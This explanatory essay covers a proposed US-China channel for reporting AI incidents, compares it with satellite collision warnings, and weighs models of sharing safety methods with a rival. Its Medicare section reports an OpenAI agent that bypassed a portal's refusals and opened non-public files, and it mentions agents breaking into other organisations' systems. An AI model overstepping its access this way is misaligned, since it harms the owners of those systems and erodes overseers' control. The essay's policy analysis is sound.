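Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but China kept its own term. The two terms seem to cover the same technology for now. A government that wanted to hide an accident could still argue that the system was not super-intelligent.

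Trump had promised little before the summit. He wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported.

Both governments wrote of the "next" exchange because they had already held one. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's commerce ministry said the first session took place during trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, lead the dialogue because they also lead the trade talks.

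This could make the dialogue fragile. The trade truce between the two countries expires in January 2027. On 16 November the US Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced chips, and China threatened countermeasures. If the trade talks collapse, the AI dialogue could stop too, as military talks did when China broke them off in 2022. The collision warnings have been less exposed to these disputes because a military squadron sends them routinely.

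*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported that the two governments had agreed, after several rounds of preparation, to hold the November exchange on the 27th. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. Whether the delegations met on the 27th is unconfirmed.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told reporters the next day that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details. Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement after the talks included that agreement. The agreement would not help anyone report an accident.

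### What counts as an incident and who reports it

Bessent said that either government should be able to tell the other quickly about a serious incident involving its models. By 17 November nobody had publicly defined a serious incident, named the staff who would run the channel, or explained what the recipient should do, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The 2014 satellite agreement at least committed China to supplying email addresses, and the US military already had numerical criteria for an emergency.

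Specialists have suggested different thresholds. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and said both leaders should quickly be told of anything affecting nuclear command systems.

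The threshold would determine how often the governments used the channel. They might exchange notices every few weeks under Triolo's trigger, but under Chan's the channel could go unused for years, and nobody would know before a crisis whether it worked.

Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need a domestic system that requires AI companies to report serious incidents. The US military finds conjunctions with its own radars, but a government usually learns of an AI accident from the company responsible or from the victim, and it may be weeks before either notices.

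### The Medicare incident

A breach in Australia in June 2026 shows what such a notice might contain and how it can go astray. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had assigned an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent tried a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent bypassed the refusals and opened non-public files.

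The portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

Most of the timeline comes from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets it out in Australian eastern time:

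| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
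| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

For the first 54 days, OpenAI may not have known what its agent had done. It found the breach while searching billions of past training and evaluation runs. It began that search after its agents broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, in July. The Australian government had not noticed the breach either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

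OpenAI then took at least 29 more days to email Services Australia. It sent the message at 2:42 a.m. to an inbox for tips from the public. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day and did not open the email for almost 36 hours. A weekend passed before its staff began to test whether the weakness was real. They rated the incident's impact "low", which probably helps explain why the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

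Under the US military's criteria, an emergency warning concerns an approach less than three days away. OpenAI's 29-day wait was nearly ten times as long. After the email arrived, Services Australia took more than five and a half days to take the portal offline. A satellite controller who took that long to act on an emergency warning would have been more than two days too late, because the two satellites would already have passed each other or collided.

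The comparison is a little unfair, because a collision warning comes before an accident and OpenAI was reporting one that had already happened. But the delay still mattered, because the portal stayed online with the same weakness for 88 days, and anyone else who found the weakness could have used it.

### The hearing

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company's response "was not good enough" and that the company "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner". OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

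Kwon also said the email went to a technical inbox and not to a minister because people at OpenAI saw the breach as a technical problem and looked for technical counterparts. He was quoted in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Looking for technical counterparts was reasonable, since a minister could not fix the servers. The mistake was to rely on a single inbox for public tips that staff checked only once a day. The Chinese government had the opposite problem when it asked for direct collision warnings in 2014, because the warnings meant for it went to diplomats first.

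OpenAI now promises to notify victims even when it doesn't fully understand what happened. It also monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm for unintended internet use. Kwon said this had allowed the company to tell the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. If a collision warning took 48 hours to arrive, a satellite controller would have about one day left of the three available to plan a manoeuvre.

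He agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without the email. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It was still reviewing tests going back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Other laboratories' agents also got into outside organisations' systems in 2026. Information Age reports that Anthropic's agents hacked other organisations' websites, and *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, on the Ukrainian site bzh.life, says Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a test.

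OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome mandatory reporting, which the Australian government is considering. A legal duty to report by a deadline would also produce reports that an international channel could pass on.

### If the portal had been Chinese

OpenAI could write directly to an agency of a friendly country. If its agent had opened files on a Chinese ministry's server, the notice might have had to go from the company to the US government, then to whichever Chinese office receives alerts, and then to the ministry. In the Australian case, the news took nine days to pass through a single government that had no reason to suspect an attack.

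A notice would matter more if the governments were suspicious of each other. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing warned in May, four months before the summit, that governments may mistake system failures for hostile acts as AI becomes more autonomous. Xiao therefore called for stronger communication about major AI incidents in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026). Christopher LaRoche similarly argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria for notices and an understanding of how to respond, one government could misread a technical event as an attack.

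So a notice between rivals would have to help the victim close the weakness and persuade it that nobody had meant to break in. Persuading it would be harder, since a spy agency caught inside a Chinese server could make the same claim. An early notice would be more convincing, because a spy agency would have little reason to reveal an intrusion that the Chinese ministry had not yet found. If the notice came three months later, after Chinese investigators had traced the intrusion to the United States, it would look like an excuse.

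### Sharing more than incident reports

Some proposals go beyond accident notices. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November he expected the two governments to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release. Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he has also suggested the dialogue could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

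The most developed American case comes from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel" because he thinks a binding agreement is probably out of reach for now. Under this approach, each country would reduce the risks of its own systems for its own security, whatever the other does. The two would also exchange limited information to help each other do this, which could include emerging threats and ways to detect dangerous capabilities.

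Sheehan's argument resembles the one for collision warnings. If a Chinese model could cause a disaster that crosses borders, Americans benefit when Chinese developers get better at preventing it, even if China gives nothing in return. His rough rule for what to share is that the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt a technique that would make a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable.

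He also wants each side to know more about the other's precautions. Otherwise, he writes, leaders will assume that the other country has abandoned safety to win the race. He argues that American officials need not believe Chinese promises, because a technical conversation often reveals whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. Such conversations do seem to show whether officials understand a risk, but their government may still do nothing about it.

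The Foreign Affairs essay *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (QOSHE, 2026) recommends that the two countries discuss how to organise safety tests but keep secret their specific tactics and anything that requires access to a model's inner workings. It blames the failure of the first official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, partly on who attended. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent diplomats more concerned with foreign policy and chip controls. The two chief trade negotiators are in charge of the new dialogue, which could repeat that mistake unless they bring specialists.

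Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technology. Thorbecke and Sheehan both want to keep chips out of the negotiations. Sheehan says the United States should leave the talks if Chinese officials only want to trade safety promises for looser export controls.

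### The case against sharing

The best argument against exchange is that the United States would be helping its closest competitor. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the United States is ahead in AI but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. The country in the lead has more to give away in an exchange. Sheehan concedes that in some areas, testing for a capability is close to learning how to build it. Bessent argued after the Shenzhen summit that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

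Incident notices can also reveal sensitive information. If an unreleased American agent broke into a Chinese server, an honest report would reveal to Beijing what the next generation of American models could do. It would also let China fix a vulnerability that American intelligence might have wanted to exploit. China could accept such reports for years without reporting its own incidents, and the United States would have no equivalent of radar to detect them.

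But a technological lead does not protect anyone from the leader's own accidents. The agent that entered the Medicare portal belonged to a leading American laboratory. The objection is therefore much stronger against sharing test methods than against reporting accidents.

It still has some force there. A victim that would soon have found the intrusion learns little from a notice except that it was an accident, while one that would never have found it, as might have happened in Australia, learns a great deal. The notices most useful to a rival are therefore also the ones that reveal most. The United States could limit this by naming the server and the date but leaving out how the agent got in, much as the military blurs the time of its last observation in a collision warning. The Chinese ministry would then have to find the weakness itself, and might take the server offline until it did.

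## Where the reasoning carries over to AI and where it fails

A government can leave sensitive details out of an incident notice. It is harder to do this with most of what American laboratories know about making AI safe, because the useful part is the method itself. Whether the United States would gain by giving such a method to China depends on conditions that collision warnings mostly meet. An accident has to hurt the sender as well as the rival, and the sender has to be able to foresee it. The help should reduce the danger and do nothing else. The two sides need to agree roughly on the size of the danger, and the rival needs to be able to act without giving up much.

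### Which accidents cross borders

Several kinds of AI accident could harm Americans even if they began in China. Developers could lose control of an AI system that acts against their wishes, and the damage could reach people anywhere. A pathogen designed with AI help would spread like any other. An agent that gets out of its test environment can reach computers in other countries, as happened on a small scale in the Medicare case. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) adds that failing autonomous weapons could set off crises and that large accidents could happen in parts of the world economy that depend on AI.

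Most everyday AI failures mainly harm people in the country where they happen. If a Chinese hospital's software misreads scans, or a chatbot gives Chinese pensioners bad advice, Americans lose almost nothing, so the sender's share of the damage, s in the earlier inequality, is close to zero. The United States might still want to help out of goodwill, but not to protect itself.

The value of making a rival safer also depends on whose system could cause a catastrophe. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a race between developers who divide their computing power between performance and safety. In one version, any competitor might cause a disaster. In the other, only the winner can, so a competitor's safety matters only in proportion to its chance of winning, and a country far ahead would gain little from making its rival safer. Orbits resemble the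 first version, since any satellite can break up, however old or primitive. It is unclear which version fits AI, but Chinese laboratories are close enough to the lead that their safety matters in both.

### Seeing the danger coming

American radars track a Chinese satellite whether or not China cooperates, so the squadron can calculate the collision probability itself. Nobody in Washington can calculate the probability of an accident in a Chinese AI laboratory, because that would require knowing what the laboratory was training, how it contained its systems and what had already gone wrong. The United States therefore usually can't warn China about a particular laboratory accident before it happens. It can report its own accidents or offer general advice, without knowing whether anyone needs the advice or follows it.

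Models that anyone can download are a partial exception. An American tester who found a dangerous flaw in a Chinese model could tell its developer, but by then many people might have copies, and the developer would probably be working on a newer model.

Hidden progress also makes mutual restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can either race or advance only as fast as safety knowledge does. They think their results might apply to the United States and China. If each firm learns of the other's progress only after a delay, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. At moderate levels of risk, the firms can sustain restraint only if the delay is short enough.

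Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, reaches a similar result for two countries that agree to pause AI development. Their computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheated later would advance faster and leave the other less time to react. In Gan's main example, monitoring remains worth its cost to both countries until month 18.9. If monitoring cost twice as much, they could not sustain a pause at all. The inputs come from an assumed scenario, so these figures don't predict how long a real agreement would last. A collision warning needs no such monitoring, because the rival doesn't have to give anything up.

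More openness would not always reduce the danger. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, find that revealing rivals' capabilities has opposing effects on risk, because the two states may discover that they are far apart or that they are nearly level and in a close race. Jensen and colleagues summarise an earlier version of this work as finding that disclosure reduces risk except in highly competitive races where cutting corners on safety almost guarantees victory.

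### Help that does more than warn

A conjunction message gives the time and distance of a predicted close approach, along with the likely errors. It can keep a spy satellite working, but it can't improve the satellite's camera. RAND argues that AI safety technology often can make the system itself more capable, and gives three examples.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a system's answers and developers train it to produce answers that get better ratings. This can make a system less harmful, but it can also make it more useful or more loyal to the Chinese Communist Party. A test of whether a system can carry out cyberattacks can also be used to train systems to carry them out. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. These designs are no safer, but they help developers who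 have few advanced chips, including Chinese developers under American export controls.

The equations in Jensen and colleagues' model suggest why greater efficiency could be a problem:

safety = A · (computing power for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

performance = B · (computing power for performance)^β

Safety means the odds that a developer avoids disaster. A and B are constants, α and β measure how much each kind of spending achieves, and θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises. If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, its safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β at 0.5 and θ at 1.5, that is about 0.84, so the odds of avoiding disaster fall by 16 per cent despite the doubled spending on safety. A discovery that let laboratories do more with the same chips would presumably have much the same effect as more chips.

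A training method also stays useful longer than a collision warning, because a laboratory can apply it to every later model, while the warning is useless once the two objects have passed.

### Agreeing on how large the danger is

Chinese and American controllers use the same laws of motion, so with the same data they would calculate much the same collision probability. In their dispute over Starlink, the two governments argued about the threshold for an emergency and missing manoeuvre plans, but they did not disagree about the physics.

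AI researchers have no formula of that kind. Gan assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if development goes ahead at full speed, and also reports results for 25 per cent. The higher figure is a judgement from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. An official who thinks the chance is well under 1 per cent would reject both figures, and no calculation from agreed measurements could settle the disagreement.

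Jensen and colleagues also model competitors that disagree about how difficult safety is. If one competitor is far more cautious than the others, giving it cheaper computing power usually lowers the chance of disaster. If it is only somewhat more cautious, doing so often raises that chance. A government therefore can't assume that helping whichever laboratory seems more cautious will make the world safer.

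Evidence about the risk might be more useful to share than methods for reducing it. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, argues that the greatest danger comes from the developer who expects the least risk and proceeds while others hold back. The commenter thinks much current safety research helps people reach a shared understanding of the risk, which would make such outliers less likely.

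### What it costs to act

A satellite controller with a day or two's notice needs only a tiny burn to avoid a collision, but an AI laboratory that learns of a flaw in its training method may have to train the model again or postpone a product while its competitors launch theirs.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how reluctant a laboratory would be to wait. The model adds up the monthly danger over the whole period of development, and the total is the cumulative hazard. At racing speed, a laboratory accepts another month's delay only if this lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. Of that, 0.0075 comes from the laboratory's impatience for profits and from its bearing only part of the danger it creates. The rest comes from the commercial prize for being first. However, Gan chose the strength of the competition so that the laboratories would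 race at an assumed speed, so these figures are implications of that speed and not measurements of real companies.

Governments may not be willing to wait either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if they considered falling behind a rival unacceptable.

The victim of an escaped agent is in a better position because it can take a server offline, as the Australians eventually did, and usually loses only some convenience. How much the recipient of a warning loses by acting on it therefore depends partly on whether it is the victim or the developer.

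### Two more terms in the inequality

For collision warnings, the sender gained if p·r·(s·D − V) + b was greater than c. Two new terms are needed for AI. Let h be the harm to the sender from any capability it hands over, and let q be the share of the safety gain that the rival gives back by taking more risks. The sender now gains if

p·r·(1 − q)·(s·D − V) + b > c + h

If q is 0, the rival keeps the whole safety gain. If q is 1, the rival takes enough extra risk to make an accident as likely as it was without the help. If q is above 1, the help makes an accident more likely.

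Suppose that a rival's laboratory has a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident that would cost the sender $300 billion, after subtracting anything the sender gains from the rival's loss, and that a safety method would cut that chance by a fifth. These numbers are illustrative, like those in the satellite example.

| Change from the example | Value to the sender before b and c |
|---|---|
| None (q = 0, h = 0) | $600 million |
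| The rival gives back half the safety gain (q = 0.5) | $300 million |
| The method also makes the rival more capable (h = $400 million) | $200 million |
| Both of these | −$100 million |
| Both, and the accident is twice as likely (p = 2 per cent) | $200 million |
| The rival more than cancels the safety gain (q = 1.2, h = 0) | −$120 million |

Setting q to 0.5 or h to $400 million does not change the sign, but doing both does. An official who considered each objection separately and dismissed it as too weak could therefore make the wrong decision.

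With both terms included, the sender breaks even when the chance of an accident is about 1.3 per cent. Two officials who agreed about everything else could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one put the risk at 1 per cent and the other at 2 per cent, and actual estimates differ by far more than that.

For a collision warning, h is roughly zero and q is probably small, since few operators would launch more satellites because they receive free warnings. Nobody has good estimates of either for an AI method. Sheehan's rule for what to share accepts a slight gain in capability in exchange for a much larger gain in safety, so it relies on h being small. But if the rival were only slightly behind, even a slight gain might help it a great deal.

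China may be getting much of this knowledge anyway. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that American researchers have written more AI safety papers with Chinese colleagues than with those of any other country since 2017. RAND grants that China's skilled researchers will probably discover most American technical secrets eventually. The United States is then mostly giving away time. RAND thinks even a few months' lead could be an important advantage, especially if AI progress speeds up. But if China would soon have found the safety method too, sharing it also brings the safety benefit forward by only those few months. A short delay makes both h and r smaller, so it doesn't by itself favour either side of the argument.

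### Why a safer system may tempt its owner

RAND compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". If AI becomes more reliable and easier to control, China's armed forces may use it in more weapons, but the systems might still fail often enough to start a crisis.

American officials once refused to share a safety device for this reason. The United States shared permissive action links, which prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation, with the Soviet Union but not with Pakistan. According to RAND, officials feared that Pakistan would feel secure enough to keep its weapons at higher readiness, and that the overall risk would rise. In terms of the inequality, they thought q might be above 1.

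*Notes on risk compensation* shows how this can happen even to a single laboratory with no competitors. The laboratory decides how much capability, x, to deploy after other people have done an amount w of safety work. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−x/w), so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. If there is no catastrophe, the laboratory gets x + k, where k is the value it puts on life without the new system, compared with zero for a catastrophe. It therefore chooses x to maximise

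e^(−x/w) · (x + k)

The best choice is x = w − k, or nothing at all if w is smaller than k. With k set at 1, the results are:

| Safety work (w) | Capability deployed (x) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% |
| 8, if x cannot exceed 3 | 3 | 31% |
| 16, if x cannot exceed 3 | 3 | 17% |

If the laboratory kept capability at 1, doubling safety work from 2 to 4 would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 39 to 22 per cent. Instead it triples capability, and the chance rises to 53 per cent. That corresponds to a q of about 1.8.

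In the last two rows, the laboratory can't add any more capability, so more safety work lowers the risk. The essay gives aviation as an example of the same pattern. Early safety improvements led to more crashes by making flying popular, since hardly anyone would fly if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes. Later improvements made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain by flying more recklessly.

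According to the essay, safety work is likely to have some net benefit in most cases, partly because people take time to respond to it. The essay doesn't claim that compensation is large for AI. Its calculation also depends on a particular formula for survival. A formula in which safety work helped mainly at low levels of capability would give a smaller q.

Competition adds another reason to take risks. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive model in which companies choose between safer systems and more capable ones. In *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager, describes a hypothetical breakthrough that makes AI safer at any given level of performance and that every company learns about. Each company can then build a riskier, more powerful system to beat the others,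 and this can cancel the whole safety gain.

In Modeling Cooperation's model, q can reach 1. It can also exceed 1, which means a net increase in risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it requires restrictive assumptions. *Notes on risk compensation* gets higher values of q more easily because it assumes that the laboratory keeps gaining from extra capability without limit.

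In both models, compensation depends on how much developers are holding back. Modeling Cooperation describes a "performance boundary", beyond which further gains are too expensive. A company already at the boundary can't respond to a safety improvement by going faster, so the improvement always reduces risk. Reckless companies are the most likely to be at it. Safety help may therefore do the most good when it goes to a rival that cares little about safety, if the rival uses it.

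American chip controls might have a similar effect. A Chinese laboratory short of chips can't raise performance much, however safe its systems become, so a pure safety method should tempt it less to try. But a method that also saved computing power would loosen the limit that kept q low.

Developers may start to hold back more. Fudenberg and Koh note that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development to give safety research time to catch up, and that the leaders of several other American AI firms supported him. If worry does slow laboratories down, a technique that eases it could lead them to speed up again.

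### When a safer rival is worth having

One reply is that a safer rival lowers everyone's risk even if it also moves faster. If Chinese developers will build powerful systems anyway, Americans are better off with those systems under control.

Fudenberg and Koh's model gives the reply some support. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. Safety knowledge advances at a fraction g of the fastest possible speed of development. A firm that gets ahead of it exposes both firms to disaster. In the simplest case the danger, λ, is the same however far ahead the firm gets. The firms can't sustain a safe pace if

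λ < (1 − g)(α − β)

and mutual racing stops being an equilibrium, a pattern that neither firm wants to leave by itself, if

λ > (1 − g)α

Between these values, the firms might race or keep to the safe pace. With α = 2, β = 1 and λ = 0.3, if safety knowledge advances at half the maximum speed, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so the firms race. If it advances at nine-tenths of the maximum speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and the firms can keep to the safe pace. When safety research is faster, a firm gives up less growth by staying within the limits of safety knowledge.

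In this model, a safety advance helps both firms equally and makes neither more capable (h is zero). The result therefore supports sharing pure safety knowledge, but not methods that also improve performance. Even pure safety knowledge may not stop the firms from racing. When Fudenberg and Koh let the danger grow steadily with the distance from safety, racing can remain an equilibrium however fast safety research goes.

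Safety research helps in both of Gan's models, but in the one about competing laboratories it is a poor substitute for slowing down. If the laboratories continue to race but each raises the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 per cent. If they slowed to a common pace instead, it would fall to 4.1 per cent. In the model of a pause between two countries, safety research that both carry out and verify extends cooperation from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

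The reply holds if q is below 1 and the remaining safety gain is worth more to the sender than the competitive ground it loses. This is most likely when an accident would harm everyone and the rival is already developing AI about as fast as it can. It also helps if the method works best on systems the rival is about to release anyway, rather than on more powerful ones it has held back out of fear.

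The reply is weakest when the help would let a cautious rival catch up. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a trailing competitor doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, provided that the competitors are only moderately hostile or the trailing one is not very capable. Help that closed the gap could then cause the deployment the leader feared.

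The sender might also become less careful as its lead shrank. The inequality leaves out this reaction, so it may overstate the case for sharing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence that competitors who fall behind make less safe choices. But its main findings came from exploratory analysis of a short, artificial race, and the experiment dealt with each player's private risk, not with disasters that hurt everyone.

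The United States could also ask for restraint in return. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain in which the country behind gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange, deliberately giving it capability. Collision warnings need no such bargain. For AI, a bargain would bring back the problem of visibility, since the leader would have to find out whether the other country had really given up the technology.

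### Which safety information is most like a collision warning

Bucknall and colleagues ask which areas of technical AI safety rivals could work on together. They examine four risks of joint work: it could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software.

The study concludes that cooperation on verification and shared protocols would be easier than on research infrastructure and evaluations. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know, so sharing them gives away little. Shared infrastructure such as a computing cluster could be used for almost anything, including building more powerful AI. The study doesn't compare the benefits of working on each area, so cooperation in a low-risk area could also achieve little.

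Bucknall and colleagues don't assess vulnerability reports or alignment techniques (ways to make a system act as its developers intend) as separate areas. Applying the conditions for collision warnings to these as well gives a rough order, with the closest likeness first:

| Information | What it tells the rival | What else it may give away | Cost of acting on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notice | What went wrong, where and when | How capable the sender's system is | Low for a victim that can close a server |
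| Vulnerability report | That a particular system has a flaw | How the sender found it | Usually low |
| Verification tool | How to check a claim about an AI system | Details of data centres and their security | Inspections or special equipment |
| Evaluation method | How to test for a dangerous ability | Ways to get more out of a model | Low, unless the model fails the test |
| Alignment technique | How to make a system behave as intended | A more useful system | New training and possible delay |

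A vulnerability report is closest in form to a collision warning. It tells the recipient about a particular danger before harm occurs, and the recipient can usually fix the flaw. It ranks below an incident notice because intelligence agencies can use software flaws as weapons and may want to keep them secret.

An incident notice benefits the United States differently from a collision warning. When an American AI agent has broken into a Chinese server, most of the direct harm falls on China. The United States gains from giving notice mainly because China is then less likely to mistake the accident for an attack, a side benefit that belongs in b. A notice may also reduce the risk of a shared disaster if Chinese laboratories can use it to check their own systems for the same failure.

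The two countries would first need to agree on what to report. Bucknall and colleagues list protocols that rivals could develop together, including a common definition of an AI incident and rules on what to share and with whom. The United States might also learn from this work, since RAND found in January 2025 that all three of China's AI regulations already required some form of incident reporting. But the two countries could still compete over the standards, because governments and companies often try to write them to their own advantage.

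Verification tools let one country check another's claims, such as how much computing power it used to train a model. They mostly confirm what a developer has already declared, so they are unlikely to improve its AI. But inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security, and a rival that helped design a tool could build in a hidden way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people to find flaws. Unlike a collision warning, a verification tool does little good until there is an agreement to verify.

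Tests for false or biased answers are fairly safe to share with a rival, but they mostly protect the rival's own users. Dangers that cross borders are covered by tests for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, which can reveal sensitive knowledge. Testers also look for ways to get the best performance out of a model, and developers can use what they find. For example, telling models to "think step by step" made them much better at many tasks, and developers have since built that instruction into some of their systems.

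Alignment techniques are the least like collision warnings. They often make a system more useful, they keep working in later models, and the sender may never learn whether the rival applied them. But a simple method can be easier to share. Early permissive action links were simple enough for the Americans to explain the basic design to the Soviet Union without revealing how their weapons worked. An alignment technique might be suitable to share if a laboratory could explain it as briefly, without describing the model it was designed for.
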